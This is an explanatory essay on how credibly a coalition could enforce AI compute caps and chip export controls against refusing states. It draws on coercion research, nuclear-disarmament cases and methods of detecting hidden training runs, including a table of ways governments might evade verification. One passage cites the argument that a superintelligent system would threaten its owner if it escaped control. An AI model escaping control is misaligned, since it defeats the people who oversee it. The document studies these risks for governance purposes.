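# Enforcing AI compute and chip export rules against states that refuse them: how credible a coalition's threats would be

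## The rules, the states that might refuse them, and the available penalties

Compute is the computing power used to train or run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Engineers measure the compute used in a training run by counting its arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations or FLOP. Governments can limit compute in two ways. An export control requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or users, and the United States has applied such controls to AI chips since 2022. A compute cap forbids training runs or clusters of chips above a stated size, or requires a licence for them. No international cap exists, though several groups have proposed one.

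AI compute rules and chip export rules both depend on what happens when a state refuses them. A non-cooperating state may reject the rules outright, break them quietly, or let others break them from its territory. An enforcing coalition is the group of states that jointly threatens or imposes penalties in response, and its threats are credible to the extent that the refusing state expects it to carry them out. There is direct evidence on chip controls, but none on enforcing a compute treaty, because no such treaty has existed. The evidence from sanctions, nuclear disputes and regional military interventions is by analogy, and some of these analogies are closer than others.

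### Why governments can control compute at all

A trained AI model is a file that anyone holding it can copy, but training one takes hardware that is expensive, specialised and hard to make. An AI chip is a processor designed for training or running AI models. Analysts usually measure a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance.

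A serious training run needs many expensive chips, which somebody has to supply. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, those chips would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. On the same assumptions, a thousand H100s would perform 10^24 operations in about twelve days. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train.

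Very few firms can produce advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and Scher and colleagues think that only two or three plants run the process used to make most AI chips. The most advanced fabrication depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) names three producers of this memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. It also identifies a less familiar bottleneck, the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory. TSMC has no rival in packaging of comparable scale or yield. Together, the governments of the United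 States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could license or block most of this trade.

However, control over new chips does not affect existing ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to named companies and attributed another 1.12 million, or about 6 percent of the total, to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller firms and unknown owners.

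China is also the growing exception to the short supply chain, because its domestic firms already produce some notable AI chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they may buy under licence, because China was building its own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that China was "probably many years behind". Bessent was defending his government's policy, so he may have overstated the gap. The lack of orders matters more for enforcement, since withholding chips does less harm to a buyer who is already choosing not to buy them.

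### How export controls and compute caps differ

Export controls bind the seller, so each government in the coalition enforces them on its own firms without needing the target state's agreement. US controls cover AI chips and chipmaking equipment and apply to dozens of countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened them again, including for chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

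A compute cap reaches further than an export rule because it governs what a state does with machines already on its own soil. A coalition can withhold goods on its own, but to enforce a cap against an unwilling government, it has to find out what is running in that government's data centres and then get the government to shut it down.

Export controls and numerical caps also have different precedents. For export controls, Scher and colleagues cite the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which Western states restricted sales to the Communist bloc during the Cold War, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which still restricts nuclear exports. For numerical caps, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warship tonnage, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Both treaties bound states that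 had signed them, so they are precedents for agreeing on a limit but offer little evidence about imposing one on a state that refuses. Scher and colleagues themselves caution that precedent shows such a plan can be carried out, not that it will work.

### A compute cap on paper

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an advocacy and research group that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, by which it means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft agreement of November 2025 is among the most detailed proposals for a compute cap. A member state would take on these duties:

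| Scale of activity | Duty of a member state |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | None |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report it beforehand, show the code and data, and get written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibit it |
| Further training, above 10^23 FLOP, of a model that predates the agreement | Prohibit it |
| Any chip cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Place it in a declared, monitored facility within 120 days |

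The sixteen-chip limit follows from the arithmetic above, because anyone who stays under it could reach the monitored range in a week but would need two years to reach the banned one. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses that need further study. The guesses are strict, since by their count between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The numbers would also have to fall over time, because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability roughly threefold each year. A fixed cap would permit more capable models every year unless research stopped as well, so the draft also restricts research.

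States outside the agreement face a presumption of denial, which means that no member may sell them AI chips or the machines that make AI chips unless the agreement's technical body authorises and tracks the sale. Other advanced chips would need authorisation too. Between members, chip sales carry a presumption of approval, but sales of chipmaking machines need the consent of the whole governing council, since a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Outsiders could still rent compute inside member countries, under monitoring, though Scher and colleagues note that members could prohibit this as well. Access to chips is therefore the main reward for joining, and it is a much weaker reward for a state that makes its own chips than for one that has to import them.

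The governing council would at first consist of the United States and China, and both would have to agree to any new decision. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by these two to draw in or suppress nearly everyone else. They may well be right, but this leaves out the hardest case, in which one of the two refuses the rules. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and propose building up to it in stages.

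Other proposals address outsiders less fully. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including the MIRI draft, and found that they focus mostly on verifying what happens inside monitored facilities. Three of the eight include export controls on AI chips, two include controls on chipmaking equipment, and only the MIRI draft restricts outsiders' access to cloud computing. The comparison covers technical measures but not the institutions that would punish a violator.

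### Four kinds of non-cooperating state

Refusal means something different depending on who refuses, and so does the coalition's leverage.

The first case is a small state that has no chip industry but has bought, or let a company bring in, a few thousand H100-equivalents. It can't replace them if the coalition stops selling, and AI chips typically last only a few years. But a thousand of them could complete a banned run in under two weeks, while cutting off sales would take years to work. If the chips have already arrived, the coalition needs either a faster penalty or a threat that deters the government from starting the run.

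A transit country may have no AI ambitions of its own, but traders divert controlled chips through it, or its data centres rent them to restricted users. Its government earns money from the business or lacks the staff to police it. The US rule of November 2026 was aimed partly at this problem. *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, published in Mint, described the rule as bringing closer scrutiny of processor exports to several countries. The coalition has a good deal of leverage over a transit country, which wants chips too and would have to give up only one line of trade.

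A supplier country has much of the leverage over the coalition. If the Dutch government declined to match a control on lithography machines, the coalition could not replace ASML, and a penalty severe enough to hurt the company would also hurt the coalition's own chip supply. Taiwan could not simply sign a treaty, because many governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its position on nuclear weapons. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but declares itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

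The remaining kind of state is a nuclear-armed power with its own chip industry, most obviously China. As China's domestic production grows, the threat to withhold foreign chips weakens, and any attack on its data centres risks a nuclear war. The United States also fits the description. It leads the enforcement of export controls, but it might refuse a compute cap that other governments adopted.

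### The penalties, from mildest to most severe

1. Denial of supply: coalition governments refuse licences for chips, and then perhaps for chipmaking machines, spare parts and rented compute. This is the penalty already in use.
2. Sanctions: the coalition restricts the target's wider trade, banking or travel. Secondary sanctions extend the penalty to third parties that deal with the target. The coalition's own exporters and banks bear part of the cost.
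3. Interdiction: coalition navies, customs services or police stop and seize shipments on their way to the target.
4. Sabotage: the coalition secretly damages chips, data centres or their power supply, by cyberattack or through agents on the ground, and can deny having done so.
5. Strikes: the coalition openly attacks a data centre or a chip plant with military force.

The MIRI draft begins with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions, and then allows members to disrupt a dangerous project by other means under a clause on "Protective Actions". It also makes the later steps easier by gathering chips in a few declared buildings, where they are easier to watch and, if necessary, disable.

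Under the draft, non-members are denied chips by default, so the coalition can't threaten to cut off a state that stays outside. The coalition can offer to restore access, or it can move on to sanctions.

### The diplomatic position in December 2026

No binding multilateral treaty on compute was in force at the start of December 2026, and public reporting shows no formal negotiation towards one. The closest arrangement between the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, is a dialogue. In September, China's Commerce Ministry said the two countries had held their first talks on AI as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Days later, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue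 amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's Foreign Ministry described an exchange on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*). The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News) gave 27 November as the date of the next session in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but whether it went ahead is unclear.

The reported topics of the US-China AI dialogue do not include limits on compute. Mint's *US-China AI Dialogue* lists safety, risk management, model testing and human oversight. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the two sides might set up a system to notify each other of incidents, but did not expect comprehensive AI governance. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the modest September results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

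Donald Trump and Xi met again in November, this time in Shenzhen. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans must stay involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks included this point, and TechRadar found in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. On the same trip, Trump declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. Yet Mint also relayed a Fox News report in which he said that he and Xi both want regulations. These statements give other governments very little evidence of whether Washington would ever back a compute cap with penalties.

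The closest treaty process at the United Nations concerns autonomous weapons, a different subject on which some of the same states stand in the way. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that on 21 November, after a week of talks in Geneva, governments agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules. Activists there said that most countries supported work towards a treaty, and they blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Agreement on AI more broadly is no closer. In Goldberg's interview with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, the two discuss how differently governments in developed and developing countries see the dangers of AI. This difference affects who would join an enforcing coalition, because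 a government that does not share the fear behind a compute cap has less reason to bear the burden of enforcing it.

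## When a threat makes a state comply

Suppose a coalition orders a government to shut down a cluster of AI chips and names a penalty for refusing. A short calculation shows what the government has to weigh. It uses five quantities, all of them the government's own estimates:

- G is what it gains by refusing instead of complying.
- d is the chance that the coalition detects the refusal.
- f is the chance of follow-through, meaning that the coalition carries out the penalty once it has detected the refusal.
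- L is the loss the penalty would inflict.
- w is the chance that the coalition inflicts the penalty even if the government complies.

If the government refuses, it gains G and expects to lose d × f × L. If it complies, it expects to lose w × L. So it complies when:

(d × f − w) × L > G

If a government puts d at 0.8, f at 0.5 and w at 0.1, and counts the penalty as a loss of 100, it expects to lose 40 by refusing and 10 by complying. It will therefore comply only if refusing would gain it less than 30. If w rises to 0.3, that limit falls to 10. The table keeps d and f fixed and varies the rest.

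| What changes | w | L | The target gives up gains below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 100 | 30 |
| Compliance looks riskier | 0.3 | 100 | 10 |
| The coalition doubles the penalty | 0.1 | 200 | 60 |
| The coalition doubles the penalty, and compliance looks riskier as a result | 0.3 | 200 | 20 |
| Punishment is as likely after compliance as after refusal | 0.4 | Any size | 0 |

A larger penalty therefore helps only while the target believes that complying will spare it. Once w equals d × f, the target expects the same treatment whether or not it complies, so increasing L gives it no more reason to comply.

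G varies widely among the states that might refuse compute rules. For a transit country, it is roughly the income from reselling chips or renting them out. For a nuclear-armed power that expects AI to decide its future security, G may exceed any loss the coalition could inflict without starting a war.

Real governments don't decide quite like this, partly because pride matters. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, a study of threats against nuclear weapons programmes, recounts that the Libyan ruler Muammar Qaddafi worried about appearing to give in to the United States even when he was ready to disarm. Domestic politics matters too, because the people who decide may escape the harm. Saddam Hussein's circle in Iraq shielded itself from sanctions that impoverished the population. Governments also misread each other, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that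 Iraq had already destroyed.

The formula also leaves out partial compliance, which is common. In 2003 Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons work but moved the programme underground and into activities it could more easily deny. A government facing a compute cap could likewise close one cluster and hide another.

### Deterrence and compellence

A threat can be meant to keep a state from starting something, which is deterrence, or to make it stop or undo something, which is compellence. The economist Thomas Schelling, who drew this distinction, observed that compellence often requires the coercer to keep punishing the target until it complies, whereas a deterrent threat lets the coercer wait and punish only if the target does what it was warned not to do.

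Scholars usually think compellence is harder than deterrence. A state that gives in to a deterrent threat only has to do nothing, and can claim that it never planned to act, while a state that gives in to a compellent threat has to change course, often in public. It may also have to trust the coercer to end a punishment that has already begun, and Pauly thinks a promise to stop is harder to believe than a promise not to start.

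Threats fail more often than they work. The studies that Pauly collects put the success rate of US threats at 18, 29 or 31 percent, depending on the counting method. In another count, the stronger side succeeded in compelling the other side 36 percent of the time.

Threats against nuclear weapons programmes appear to work much better. Pauly lists 21 attempts to coerce a state over such a programme and finds that 15 of them, or 71 percent, produced a concession. But he defines success generously. He counts any nuclear concession, including temporary ones and South Africa's disarmament from 1989, which he attributes mainly to the end of apartheid. By his dates, only 10 of the 21 attempts produced a lasting concession. Some of the targets, such as West Germany, Taiwan and South Korea, also depended on the United States for their defence, so Washington had leverage over them that it would not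 have over a rival.

For compute rules, deterrence and compellence differ largely in timing. A warning not to build a large cluster is deterrence, while a demand to shut one down or open it to inspectors is compellence. The world already has some 20 million frontier AI chips, so a coalition that formed now would often be asking governments to give up something they have. Under the MIRI draft, members would deny chips to non-members by default, so they would begin by punishing outsiders and would have to persuade each one that the punishment would stop if it complied.

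### Why a stronger threat can make compliance look less safe

A coercer that says "stop or I'll shoot" also implies that it won't shoot if the target stops. Pauly calls this implied promise coercive assurance. Unlike a reward, it offers the target nothing extra, only the withholding of the punishment. In the formula, assurance is whatever keeps w low. Policymakers tend to neglect it. Pauly counted the threats and assurances in US National Security Strategy documents since 1987 and found, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

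His main claim is that the steps a coercer takes to make its threat more believable tend to make its assurance less believable. He calls this the assurance dilemma. The simplest cause is power, because a very strong coercer can threaten convincingly, but little prevents it from attacking a state that has just disarmed. Some coercers want to attack anyway and use diplomacy as cover. Sincere coercers can also end up punishing a state that complied, for three reasons.

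1. Several demands share one penalty. If the same sanctions punish a weapons programme and human rights abuses, a government that gives up the weapons still suffers the sanctions. Schelling noticed that his own children defied his threats when he was "mad already".
2. The coercer loses control of its coalition. More partners mean a heavier penalty, but some of them may want more than the coercer does and may be able to punish on their own. The same problem arises at home. In 2017 the US Congress passed a law that restricted the president's power to lift certain sanctions on Russia.
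3. Compliance reveals something new. A government that admits to a secret programme may anger the coercer, or give it evidence that justifies a harsher penalty.

An unrelated crisis can also undo a bargain. In August 2023 the United States agreed to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue in return for five detainees. Iran freed them in September, and the money went to Qatar, to be released under supervision. Before Iran had used any of it, Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and Washington pressed Qatar to freeze the money again.

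Pauly recommends a remedy for each of the three problems. The coercer can attach a separate penalty to each demand, keep potential spoilers out of the bargaining, and show the target privately how much it already knows.

The assurance dilemma applies to compute caps. Gathering chips in a few declared buildings, as the MIRI draft would require, raises d and probably f. But a government that declares its chips also tells the coalition where to strike, so w may rise too. Iraq faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when a list of its former weapons sites could have served as a list of bombing targets.

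### South Africa and Iraq: punishment with no way out

In July 1977 Soviet satellites photographed a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. The United States threatened serious consequences and France threatened to withhold reactor fuel. South African officials denied everything until the Americans offered photographs. The government then cancelled its planned test and pledged not to develop nuclear explosives, but it secretly built six bombs over the following years.

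Pauly uses South African government documents to show that the country's leaders believed the threats. They refused because they expected punishment either way. Andre Buys, who later chaired a working group on nuclear strategy at the state arms company, recalled the reasoning: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty." Much of the world was also pressing them over apartheid, and their embassy in Washington reported that US policy had a momentum that would be hard to stop.

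Sanctions on South Africa became much more painful in the 1980s, and one estimate puts the cost of financial sanctions alone at $15 billion to $27 billion. Ministers reviewed the nuclear programme in September 1985 and kept it. President Ronald Reagan had tried to separate the nuclear issue from apartheid, but in 1986 Congress overrode his veto and passed a sanctions law that covered both. A US envoy told South Africa's foreign minister that relief from the broader sanctions would depend on domestic reform, and that signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars all but five states from having nuclear weapons, would not be enough.

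South Africa dismantled its bombs after F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989, and it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. The United States lifted the 1986 sanctions the same day. By then de Klerk had conceded on both nuclear weapons and apartheid. Pauly thinks South Africa disarmed mainly because white leaders did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a Black-majority government. The case is therefore good evidence of how coercion fails, but much weaker evidence of how it succeeds. It also shows a drawback of separating demands. To offer South Africa a deal on nuclear weapons alone, the United States would have had to relax its pressure over apartheid. A compute coalition with other grievances against its target would face a similar choice.

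Iraq offers better evidence of what a target believed, because Saddam recorded his private meetings and US forces captured the tapes in 2003. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council made sanctions relief depend on Iraq's cooperation with weapons inspectors. Iraq destroyed its chemical and biological weapons, but it did so secretly and destroyed many of the records too. It hoped for a short inspection and feared that a full confession would give Washington a pretext to attack, so it generally admitted only what it thought the inspectors already knew.

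This pattern held even when the inspectors suddenly learned more. In August 1995 Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and a senior figure in the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and talked to UN inspectors. Iraqi officials listed what he could reveal and then disclosed it themselves. To shift the blame to him, they moved boxes of documents to his chicken farm and directed inspectors there. The disclosures were largely honest, but they convinced Western governments that Iraq was a skilled deceiver and must be hiding more.

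Meanwhile, sanctions relief became less likely. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the idea that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations, and in October 1998 Congress made removing Saddam's government official US policy. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". He stopped cooperating that year and accepted the air strikes that followed. In the formula, w had reached d × f.

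From 1998 onwards, a different explanation works about as well as Pauly's. The United States was now demanding Saddam's removal, and no ruler gains by avoiding a penalty if complying means his own overthrow. Pauly also acknowledges that his theory fails to explain why Saddam let the inspectors return in November 2002, when American forces were gathering and he had little reason to expect mercy. Saddam had almost nothing left to hide, so he gave up little by conceding, but he did so under threat and without assurance.

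### Libya and Iran: making compliance safer

Many American officials believed the invasion of Iraq frightened Qaddafi into giving up his nuclear programme in December 2003. The timing is suggestive, but his earlier response to US threats doesn't fit this explanation well. He took those threats more seriously after the attacks of 11 September 2001, yet in late 2001 or early 2002 his government paid A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who ran a black market in nuclear technology, between $100 million and $200 million for a uranium enrichment plant.

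According to Pauly, the United States and Britain succeeded because they made compliance look safer. They began in 1998 by separating their demands. UN sanctions would end if Libya handed over two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, while US sanctions would stay in place over chemical and nuclear weapons. Libya surrendered the suspects in 1999 and got the promised relief. When weapons talks began in 2003, the United States and Britain kept them secret from Israel and from hardliners within the US government.

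The United States and Britain also used their intelligence carefully. In October 2003 the CIA and Britain's MI6 seized centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya. John Bolton, a State Department official who did not know about the talks, wanted to announce the seizure publicly. The CIA's director stopped him, and two officials flew to Tripoli to tell the Libyans in private. Inspectors were in the country within two weeks. In November the CIA gave Libya a recording of Khan discussing the programme with the official who ran it, and Libya then admitted much more. Qaddafi's son later said that this discretion had reassured his father.

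On 14 December the United States announced that its soldiers had captured Saddam. Libya then asked for a delay, although the news should have hurried Qaddafi if threats alone had been driving events. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, telephoned Qaddafi to promise a positive response, and Libya announced its disarmament on 19 December.

The threat still mattered. Qaddafi wanted relief from sanctions and feared an attack, and nothing in the case suggests he would have disarmed without either. Some scholars also argue that his programme was too poor to be worth much, which would mean G was small. Pauly replies that Libyan leaders believed in the programme and thought they were only a few years from a bomb. His evidence is thinner here than for Iraq, because it relies heavily on American and British participants who had reason to credit their own diplomacy. Assurance probably explains the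 timing of the deal better than Qaddafi's reasons for wanting one.

A compute coalition that found a hidden cluster could likewise show the government its evidence before telling anyone else, so that a confession would reveal little the coalition didn't already know. But this can expose the source of the evidence. The CIA knew that seizing the ship might cost it informants inside Khan's network.

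In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and closer inspection in a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The deal is usually explained by new leaders in Washington and Tehran and the rewards on offer. Pauly adds that Iran entered negotiations only after the danger of an Israeli strike had passed, which is hard to explain if credible threats produce concessions. The Obama administration limited its demands to the nuclear programme, leaving out missiles and foreign policy, and Iran insisted on separating the sanctions in the same way. The administration also worked out legislation limiting how far Congress could interfere with sanctions relief. International inspectors already knew a good deal about Iran's past weapons work, so a deal would expose less.

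Iran's behaviour in 2003 is a partial counterexample. After the invasion of Iraq, an American official was asked what lesson Iran should draw and replied, "Take a number." The reply offered no assurance, yet Iran still curtailed its weapons programme. When L is very large, a government may make some concession even if compliance looks risky. But the United States got a programme that was smaller and better hidden. A similar result would be a poor one for compute rules, because even a fairly small hidden cluster could complete a banned run.

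### What happens after a coercer breaks its promise

Libya's 2003 bargain lasted less than eight years. In 2006 Britain and Libya signed a joint letter promising not to use force against each other. In 2011 Britain, the United States and their allies intervened in Libya's civil war, and their air power helped rebels overthrow Qaddafi. Pauly finds from memoirs and press accounts that the bargain played almost no part in the White House debate. Officials believed that Qaddafi was about to massacre civilians, and none of the senior advisers appears to have mentioned nuclear weapons. The promise may have been sincere in 2003, but by 2011 the United States had a new administration, which was dealing with a different problem.

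What happened to Qaddafi made such promises less believable but not worthless, and Iran signed its own deal only four years later. Pauly explains this by arguing that targets worry most about immediate betrayal, in which they comply and the sanctions stay. If they feel safe from this, they may accept some risk that a later government will change its mind.

The American withdrawal from the Iran deal in 2018 may have done more damage. It came only three years after the deal, under a new president, and confirmed that a US administration cannot bind its successor. Survey experiments by Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro, which Pauly cites, found that a reputation for breaking past bargains weakens a state's later assurances. Pauly's list of coercion attempts records no new Iranian concession after 2018. UN sanctions returned in 2025, the same year Israel and the United States bombed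 Iranian nuclear sites. The lack of new concessions is consistent with a collapse of trust, but Iran had other reasons to hold out, and a single case can't separate these explanations.

A sensible compute agreement would depend less on distant promises. A coalition could deliver new chips in instalments as a state moves its existing clusters into monitored buildings. If a later government broke the bargain, the state would lose future deliveries but keep the chips it had already received. Chips wear out within a few years, so the deliveries would have to continue, which would also give the coalition some lasting leverage. This approach does not help with a state that makes its own chips.

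### Whether shared fear could replace enforcement

The calculation so far has treated G as fixed, but G would shrink if governments came to believe that superintelligence was likely to destroy them, and a small penalty or none might then be enough. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a version of this argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, which are that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and chiefly concerned with survival. They argue that a race is disastrous under these assumptions, for three reasons. A rival that saw the United States nearing such an advantage might attack first. A system able to defeat any army would threaten its owner if it escaped control. Whoever controlled the system at home would have enough power to end democratic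 government.

They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both sides at 1, and holding back while its rival races at 0. If the rival holds back with probability p, restraint has an expected value of 4p and racing has an expected value of 3p + (1 − p), so the state prefers restraint whenever p is above one half. In a prisoner's dilemma, the state would value racing alone more than mutual restraint, say at 5, and would race whatever it expected its rival to do.

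If states are in a trust dilemma, the coalition's main task is to prove to each state that the others are holding back, so it needs good inspectors more than severe penalties. Katzke and Futerman include enforcement in their plan for cooperation, but it has a much smaller role in their model.

The weak point in Katzke and Futerman's argument is its assumption that governments agree about the danger. They don't defend this assumption, because their aim is to show that the case for racing defeats itself. They also acknowledge that researchers disagree about how soon superintelligence might arrive and how likely people are to lose control of it. A government that expects AI to improve gradually, or trusts its own engineers to control it, would not rank the outcomes as Katzke and Futerman do. Trump's declaration in November against global regulation of superintelligence suggests that his government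 does not want mutual restraint above all.

The level of a compute cap is also a problem. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy, so a state could give it up without losing much. But the ban in the MIRI draft would start at a level that dozens of existing models have already passed. A government could fear superintelligence and still want models of that size for its industry, so its G would include their commercial value. The cap could be set higher, but that would leave less margin for error.

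Shared fear can even raise G. A government that believes AI could give one side a decisive advantage, and suspects the coalition of pursuing it, has a stronger reason to refuse the rules. Fear supports compliance only if the coalition also binds itself to them.

### Reassuring a state that fears the coalition's own AI

An enforcing coalition led by the United States would have to persuade its target that compliance will not be punished, which Pauly calls coercive assurance. It would also have to persuade the target that a state that gives up advanced AI will not later be at the mercy of those that kept it. Patell and Guest (2026) address this second fear in *Demonstrating Restraint*, though they aim to prevent a rival from starting a war to stop American AI development and do not discuss enforcing compute caps.

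They use "restraint" to mean a US decision not to threaten its adversaries' survival even if it had AI systems that would let it do so easily. They examine two ways to make this believable. A costly signal is an action or commitment whose burden on a state reveals something about its intentions or changes its incentives, such as a public promise that would damage the government's reputation if broken. A foreclosure guarantee, as they call it, is a step that makes the attack difficult or impossible. Their proposals include writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the specifications that govern AI models and using hardware to prevent systems from having certain capabilities.

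AI is harder than most subjects of diplomacy for two reasons, one of which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A promise has to hold in a future where the United States is far stronger, and a penalty for breaking it that looks large today may look trivial by then. An aggressive government could keep its word until it had a decisive advantage, and then break it. Reputation gives little protection, because American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, especially if they thought the country had gained.

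The other difficulty, the type shift problem, is that intentions change. Officials leave office, and those who stay may want different things once they have overwhelming power. A rival could believe everything the current president says and still be afraid, and Libya in 2011 and Iran in 2018 give it reason to be.

Patell and Guest conclude that a promise of restraint is hard to make credible if a rival is certain that the United States alone will gain a decisive advantage. They are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which the rival doubts that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. A modest increase in the rival's confidence in that promise might then be enough to prevent a war. If the rival expects to catch up eventually, the promise has to last only until then.

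A state that complied with a compute cap imposed by force would lose its one remaining reassurance, the prospect of catching up, so the coalition's promise would have to hold for as long as the cap did. If coalition members accepted the same cap and opened their own data centres to inspection, the state would have less to fear from them and would need to rely less on their good intentions.

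## Detecting a violation without the target's help

The example in the last section set d, the chance that the coalition detects a refusal, at 0.8. That may be too low for a very large cluster of chips and is probably far too high for a small one. A government that admits no inspectors can choose which to build. The chance that outsiders detect a violation depends first on how much hardware the forbidden activity requires.

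### How large a forbidden training run has to be

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Suppose training uses 40 percent of that, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. One chip then gets through about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, and a run of 10^24 FLOP, where the MIRI draft's ban begins, takes about 29,000 chip-days. (The draft's own timings are about two and a half times shorter, because they assume a lower-precision number format and slightly better use of the chips.)

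Each chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts (kW), including cooling and networking equipment. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW), or 1.3 kW each. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate about 150 MW, or 1.5 kW each.

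| Training run | H100s | Time needed | Power draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 16 | 5 years | 22 kilowatts |
| 10^24 FLOP | 750 | 39 days | 1 MW |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | 29 days | 1.4 MW |
| 10^24 FLOP | 10,000 | 3 days | 14 MW |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1,000 | 40 years | 1.4 MW |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | 145 days | 140 MW |

A frontier project, taken here as a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, needs something like 100,000 chips and as much electricity as a small city. A government can't make it inconspicuous by using far fewer chips for longer, because on 1,000 chips it would take 40 years. A run just over the strict cap would be less conspicuous, since it needs only 1,000 chips for a month, in a building that uses about as much power as a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse.

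The row for 10,000 chips points to another problem, which is that an owner could hide a banned run in a data centre that everyone knows about. A data centre of that size might spend most of its time running a bank's software or a chatbot. If no inspector can go inside, its owner could complete a banned run in three days and then return to ordinary work.

Detection also has to come before training ends, because a trained model is easy to copy. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a MIRI analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that the largest openly released models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a single disk. Even a government that deleted every copy of a forbidden model could not prove to others that none remained. If a coalition finds the cluster 40 days after the start of a 29-day run, it can still punish the government, but it can no longer prevent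 the model from existing.

### What outsiders can see

States check on each other's weapons with their own satellites, signals interception and other intelligence, which diplomats call national technical means. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) applies the term broadly to AI and lists ten methods, grouped by whose agreement each one needs. It also gives an example of how a government might evade each method.

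| Method | Whose agreement it needs | How a government might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial imaging | Nobody's, though aircraft need airspace | Conceal the building or its heat |
| Energy monitoring | Nobody's, if spies supply the grid data | Mask the load among other heavy users |
| Customs records | Trading partners' | Use home-made or older chips |
| Financial intelligence | Banks' and their governments' | Buy through front companies |
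| Whistleblowers | Nobody's | Keep the team small and secret |
| Data centre inspections | The target's | Hide hardware or falsify logs |
| Chip factory inspections | The target's | Hide production capacity |
| AI developer inspections | The target's | Move the work to an unregistered body |
| Chip location tracking | Chipmakers' | Fake the location |
| Reporting by the chip itself | Chipmakers' | Alter the chip's built-in software |

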